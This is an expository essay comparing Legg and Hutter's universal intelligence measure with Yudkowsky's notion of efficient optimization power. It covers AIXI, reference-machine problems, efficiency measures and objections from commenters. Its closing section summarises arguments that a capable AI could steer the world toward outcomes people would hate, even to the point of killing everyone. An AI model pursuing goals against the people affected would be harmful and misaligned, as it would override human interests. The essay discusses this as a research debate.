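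The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gets credit for 10, which follows from adding 2 each time, but not for 58, even though a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next.

Simple environments dominate the sum. Suppose only three environments exist, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A learner that earns rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in them scores 0.091. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.001. Legg and Hutter therefore give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude program that records which actions have earned reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

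Legg and Hutter then improve the crude program in two steps. If it remembers the last two rounds, it can learn a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". If it also looks two rounds ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide. Climbing brings no reward at first, but an agent that keeps climbing and sliding earns over five times as much reward as one that rests at the bottom. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment on the list, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but think some learning algorithms might do well compared with them, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

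The formula uses expected reward, so luck doesn't count. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player gets a note only by saying "Yes", but the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "No" to the thirteenth note and live. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the more intelligent answer, given what a player could know.

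No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random environments, testing an agent in each and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for some purposes. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes each length by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence also changes by at most a constant.

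Agents that act have no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved with a construction that works roughly as follows:

1. Pick any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but pays nothing ever again once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
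3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets almost all the weight.
4. Let AIXI plan with those weights. It will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so.

If the tiny reward is 0.01, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from any deviation. It will therefore stay with a policy from which it expects 0.3, even if another policy would actually earn 0.9. Because it never deviates, it never finds out that the threat was empty.

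If the policy in the first step is nearly the worst possible, this AIXI will score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. One can also keep AIXI the same and change the test to favor certain policies. Suppose an environment with 99.9% of the weight gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's first move is left, and no reward if it is right. Every agent that starts by going left scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. For some choice of machine, even a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score.

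Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines. It is hard to say which machines are simple. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. We could also require the original to run the rigged machine's programs with few extra bits, but as Leike and Hutter point out, we would first have to choose the original.

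The baseline for optimization power has a similar problem. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested giving simpler outcomes more weight, but this would lead to the difficulty that Leike and Hutter found, because those weights also depend on a reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula, although it welcomes the idea of measuring performance across many environments.

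Yudkowsky's measure is more stable than Legg and Hutter's in one respect, since changing the baseline never reverses the order of two results. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. So if one agent outscores a second on Legg and Hutter's measure, the second does better in some environment, and a machine that gives that environment enough weight will reverse the ranking. The score is still usable if the tester names the machine, but it isn't the objective quantity Legg and Hutter hoped for.

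### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". An intelligent process has to hit narrow targets in many domains, including unfamiliar ones, while using few resources. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he quotes several definitions by AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's. He considers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's definition about as close as possible to his own, short of measuring optimization in bits. They define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

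His examples of narrow optimizers are bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither builds what the other does, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue is narrow in the same way. It could beat Kasparov at chess, but if the rules had allowed any means of winning, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table. That would have taken far less optimization than playing well, but Deep Blue had no model of kicks and no defence against them.

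Yudkowsky wanted a definition that would treat such shortcuts as creative. He also wanted to compare minds with different goals, and to recognize intelligence by observation without assuming a goal in advance. An IQ test doesn't meet these needs because it is built around people. He compared using one to judging the Wright brothers' aircraft by a "Fly-Q" test standardized on pigeons. He accepted that his own definition couldn't provide a practical test for real-world problems.

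| Question | Legg and Hutter's intelligence | Yudkowsky's intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the goal come from? | The environment, through rewards | The process itself, and an observer infers it |
| Must the process represent the goal? | No | No |
| What does the score average over? | All computable environments, mostly simple ones | Many domains, with no stated list or weights |
| Which resources count? | Time and trials in the environment | Those, plus computation, memory, materials and so on |
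| Can non-agents qualify? | Only with actions, observations and rewards | Yes, if they steer efficiently in many domains |

The first row describes a real difference. A brilliant stamp collector who cares only about stamps may ignore a test that rewards her with points and score no better than a random agent, even though she could outwit every other collector in the country. In Yudkowsky's approach, an observer infers what she wants and then measures how well she gets it, but the measurement will be wrong if the observer infers the wrong goal.

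Choosing a goal from outside also affects which creatures rank as most intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Yudkowsky's definition does not specify which domains and resources count, or how much each counts. A reader named Toby asked him for a single worked example that measured intelligence and not just optimization power, and wrote that he found the definition no more precise than Legg and Hutter's. It is less precise, because Legg and Hutter specify which environments count and, once someone chooses a reference machine, how much each counts.

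### Evolution, Deep Blue, a tiger, a human and the Outcome Pump

| Process | Legg and Hutter's score | Optimization power | Efficient across domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None until someone defines its actions and rewards | Enormous | Works in many domains, but slowly |
| Deep Blue | Very low | High in chess | No |
| Tiger | Probably above Deep Blue's | High when hunting | No |
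| Human | Unknown | High | Yes, compared with other animals |
| Outcome Pump | None, since it isn't an agent in their sense | High until breakdowns intervene | Depends on whether resets count |

Both definitions make Deep Blue unintelligent, for slightly different reasons. Legg and Hutter imagine changing the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless without human help. Yudkowsky's kick instead keeps the task the same and varies the means. The tiger couldn't deal with a tank or poisoned meat, because it didn't evolve to handle anything like them. But it can presumably learn from rewards that one path leads to food and another doesn't. That ability should put the tiger above Deep Blue by the same standard that puts the crude record-keeping program there.

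Yudkowsky needs the word "efficient" most when he discusses natural selection. Natural selection works in every domain that affects reproduction, from the chemistry of venom to the shape of wings, and human engineers still can't match its products in many respects. But it has to test designs on living organisms. He argues that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs, and he treats evolution as the limiting case of a designer with no intelligence. One reader thought this unfair, because evolution has also produced ways of evolving faster, such as sexual reproduction. Yudkowsky had already distinguished improvements to the process from improvements to its products, but the objection is still a reason not to set evolution's intelligence at exactly zero.

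The Outcome Pump doesn't fit Legg and Hutter's framework because it can collect more reward than any agent could. Suppose there are two equally simple environments. One gives a reward only if the first move is left, and the other only if it is right. No agent can know before its first move which environment it is in, so none can average more than half the reward across the two. But a pump that controls a random button-presser, and resets time unless the reward arrives, collects the full reward in both. In the game with the $10 notes, the pump could be set to accept only futures in which the player wins money and survives.

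Such a device could outscore AIXI, which has the highest score of any agent, because the formula requires agents to choose based on what has already happened, whereas the pump's "choice" depends on what happens next. Yudkowsky's measure of power applies to the pump too, because the measure depends only on how improbable the outcome was.

### Rewriting one definition as the other

For a single task, we can translate between optimization power and reward. With the wall of ten light switches, an environment could give a reward of 1 if nine or more lights end up on and 0 otherwise. An agent that sets the switches at random gets an average reward of 11/1,024, the baseline probability of the target. A caretaker who always succeeds gets 1. The base-two logarithm of the ratio of the caretaker's reward to the random agent's is 6.5 bits, the same as the optimization power of getting at least nine lights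 on.

The two measures can disagree when we combine several tasks, because one averages rewards and the other averages logarithms. Suppose there are two equally weighted tasks, and random action succeeds half the time at the easy one and once in 2²⁰ attempts at the hard one.

| Agent | Success at the easy task | Success at the hard task | Average reward | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100% | As often as chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
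| Gifted | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.25 |

The reliable agent earns more reward, and the gifted one exerts more optimization. This difference is more than a matter of wording. Reward is the more useful measure for an employer who needs the easy task done every day, while bits of optimization are more useful to someone who wants to know whether the agent could ever do the hard task.

Efficiency can partly be written into the goal. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal thought the word "efficient" was unnecessary, because the function that the agent optimizes can include a penalty for any resource it uses. For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 for hitting a target on the first try and 0.0001 less for each additional try. An agent that needs 100 tries would receive about 0.99. Blind search for a one-in-2²⁰ target would receive about 0.005 on average, because it would usually fail to find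 the target before the reward fell to zero.

This works only for resource use that the environment can register. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalize computation, so AIXI can consider infinitely many environments between one move and the next. They answer the objection that a gigantic table of stored answers could pass their test by saying they don't care whether an agent is clever or "absurdly inefficient", as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They think resource limits in a definition of intelligence are either superfluous, because reality imposes them anyway, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

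The rat example is a good argument about what "intelligence" ordinarily means. But Legg and Hutter also say that a key goal of AI research is to get the most intelligence per unit of computation. So they value the quantity that Yudkowsky wants to measure, but disagree with him about what to call it. They also agree with him that an agent should need few trials in the world, since slow learners miss out on rewards. The dispute is therefore about whether a measure of intelligence should account for hardware and computation.

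### How to count efficiency

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization power and dividing by the resources used. Suppose two systems each hit a target that one in 2²⁰ random tries would hit. The first needs about a million tries and the second needs 100. Both exert 20 bits of optimization power, but the second gets about ten thousand times as many bits per try.

Another option is to compare each system with blind search, by taking the base-ten logarithm of the number of tries that blind search would need divided by the number the system needs. The last row of the table adds someone guessing the result of a coin toss:

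| System | Power | Tries | Bits per try | Orders of magnitude better than blind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Second | 20 bits | 100 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Coin guesser | 1 bit | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Division makes the coin guesser, which guesses blindly, look more than twice as efficient as the second system. The logarithm gives every blind search a score of zero, whatever the size of its target.

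Yudkowsky later found a similar fault in his own suggestion. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios of bits to operations are equal, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Using the logarithm of the number of operations supports his view. If we count each operation as one try, the first mind is hardly better than blind search, and the second is almost 12 orders of magnitude better.

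In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025) propose this kind of logarithm as a measure of intelligence in living things, including those without brains. They compare the effort an organism's search takes with the effort a random search would take. On assumptions they consider conservative, their estimates range from about 10² times better than blind search, for amoebas crawling towards a chemical signal, to about 10²¹ times better, for flatworms regrowing their heads in a barium solution. Barium makes the worms' heads fall apart, and the worms then grow new heads that tolerate it.

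Such estimates depend heavily on the blind search chosen for comparison. Suppose a worm has 20,000 genes and must change the activity of the right five. There are about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of five. If it needs the right six, there are about 9 × 10²² sets, and the estimate rises by 3.5 orders of magnitude, although the worm does nothing different. The figures are good evidence that the worm isn't searching at random, but they don't help much in comparing it with an amoeba, whose problem has a different baseline.

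Natural selection also does well on this scale. In the earlier example with 100 genes, selection needed about 450 copies to reach an organism that random shuffling would take 10³⁰ tries to find, so it beat blind search by 27 orders of magnitude. That conflicts with giving evolution an intelligence of zero, unless the comparison is with human engineers. Taking the logarithm also doesn't resolve Legg's objection about structured problems. A child could follow the routine of solving a panel of 1,000 switches by watching a dial, yet it beats blind search by 298 orders of magnitude.

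The number of tries is only one possible measure of the resources a system uses. If the second system in the table checks 10,000 possibilities in a model before each try, and each check uses as many resources as a try, it loses its advantage. The Outcome Pump's score depends entirely on whether resets count as tries. If each reset counts, the pump is a blind search and scores zero. If futures that end in a reset never happen, the pump succeeds on its first try every time, and its score rises as the target narrows.

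In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of generalizing to new situations by the sum of built-in knowledge and experience, then averages over a set of tasks. Chollet thinks a chess program's skill alone is little evidence of its intelligence, because the skill can come from rules its programmers wrote or from millions of practice games.

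Applying this to the two systems above requires knowing how the second one learned to hit the target in 100 tries. The system deserves the credit if it worked out where to look from a handful of examples, but its designers deserve most of the credit if they gave it a map of the area around the target. Yudkowsky made a related suggestion in *Optimization*, that one might measure how much earlier thinking it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. Chollet also doubts that a universal set of tasks is the right standard, and proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do, with both starting from similar knowledge.

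### Wealth, limbs and exhaustive search

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined the village idiot learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then achieve far more than Einstein because he could think of logging in, which would never occur to Einstein, but nobody would call him the more intelligent of the two.

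Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that intelligence also requires efficiency. If we count the money as a resource, the idiot's results are no longer impressive. The password is harder to classify because it is knowledge. If we count all knowledge as a resource, a doctor who has learned a lot may look less efficient than one who makes a lucky guess. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem by testing both men in the same environments, and the password works in very few of them.

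Hanson thought that simply dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed using the economist's production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. It shows how much the output changes when one input increases and the others stay the same. In humans, for example, researchers can study how performance varies with IQ when other inputs are similar. Hanson wrote that even this is difficult, and that he didn't know how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

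In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving", but he also saw problems with Hanson's alternative. Economists can add up different inputs because markets put prices on them. A mind that would trade one unit of memory for two units of processing may be right about their value, or it may be bad at using its processor. We can't use market prices to tell which if we are measuring the intelligence of the market itself. Information is also hard to price by the unit, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.

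He fell back on a partial ordering in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose one system gets 20 bits in an hour and 22 in ten hours, while another gets 15 in an hour and 30 in ten. The first is better at short tasks and the second at long ones, and a single number for each would hide that. A reader suggested treating the ability to use additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence, which seems sensible for such cases.

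Nominull, a commenter on *Optimization*, raised another objection. If intelligence is the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would immediately make him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses power, not intelligence, and that someone who can still bend the world to his will without limbs must be very intelligent. The distinction is right, but dividing optimization power by resources doesn't capture it. If the man could exert 40 bits with four limbs and 30 with two, he would go from 10 bits per limb to 15, so by this measure the amputation would make him more intelligent.

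A more extreme case is a brilliant AI on a disk that is connected to sensors and a power supply but has no way to affect anything. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* thought that this AI would wrongly count as having no intelligence under Yudkowsky's definition. In a similar discussion about Deep Blue, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could tell such a machine from an inert metal box. One way is to connect it to something it can affect and see what it does. Legg and Hutter's score depends on what an agent *would* do in each environment, so it can be high even if the agent never gets to act. They would add that until someone connects the AI, its intelligence is unobservable and makes no practical difference.

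Tim Tyler points out that exhaustive search usually beats other methods if the resources it uses are ignored. This is a decisive objection to choosing between search methods by optimization power alone, and Yudkowsky includes the word "efficient" to meet it. The objection has less force against Legg and Hutter's measure, because an agent that tries everything in the real environment may find the reward too late. But it still applies to an agent that searches exhaustively by computation before acting, as AIXI does, and AIXI gets the top score.

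All these replies depend on knowing what a resource is. One reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as anything that could serve more than one goal but, once used for one, is no longer available for another. Electricity is a resource for a household because power that runs the heater can't also run the oven. The reader concluded that it never makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent achieves its ultimate goal. A machine whose only goal is to win one game of chess gives up nothing by burning all the fuel in the country, but its owners lose fuel they could have used for something else. So efficiency in this sense depends on whose alternative uses we count, and someone comparing two machines will normally count her own.

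### What an argument about dangerous AI needs

Yudkowsky had a practical reason to separate power from intelligence. In *Optimization*, he claims that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. An AI whose actions kill everyone does the same harm whether or not philosophers consider it "really intelligent", and an AI that can barely steer the future can do little harm or good. *Mathematical measures of optimization power* also recommends talking about optimization processes instead of "intelligence", because people often find intelligence mysterious or imagine something human.

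Optimization power is a better guide to how dangerous an AI is than Legg and Hutter's intelligence score. A system that could design a deadly virus and do nothing else would score about as badly as Deep Blue. But having many bits of optimization power isn't enough to make a system dangerous, since Deep Blue had plenty on a chessboard and endangered no one. To argue that an AI is dangerous, one must also show that it has power over outcomes that matter to people, and give some reason to think that it ranks those outcomes differently than they do.

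Roko, a reader of *Optimization*, accepted the definition but denied that it had to fit a technological singularity, a period of runaway progress driven by AI or other technology. He argued that optimization takes place over a known set of states, but the people who start a singularity can't describe the states it may lead to. Yudkowsky answered that a singularity would only find new routes to old goals. For example, people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want what candle-makers wanted, although they use parts of nature that candle-makers had never heard of. Roko replied that the goals can also be new. A three-year-old has no concept of mathematical elegance, but may grow up to value it for its own sake.

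Roko's point limits what the measure can do, since people can't rank states they can't describe, but it does little to weaken the warning about AI. A process can be dangerous while pursuing an old and simple goal, and one that acquires new goals is harder to predict.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as a combination of predicting and steering. A driver on the way to the airport predicts when a traffic light will change, and steers by choosing turns that get her there. Good predictors of the same event tend to agree because there is only one right answer, but two equally good drivers may be going to different places. So on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an AI could understand the world as well as anyone and still steer it toward outcomes that people would hate.

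AIXI can both predict and steer, since it forecasts what each action will lead to and then picks the best action. Natural selection and the Outcome Pump only steer, and a weather model only predicts. The newer account therefore fits minds more closely than the 2008 idea of squeezing the future, which Yudkowsky devised to cover mindless processes too.

In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for treating intelligence as pure optimization, separate from the experience, bodies and social relationships that shape actual minds. In his view, an AI's values will depend a good deal on how people build it and what it learns from them. Goertzel also defines intelligence by goals, and Legg and Hutter quote his definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments". He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether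 becoming more capable, in the way that real systems do, also makes some goals more likely than others. This can't be settled by measuring optimization in bits or by using Legg and Hutter's formula, because both measure how well a process reaches a goal that someone has already specified.
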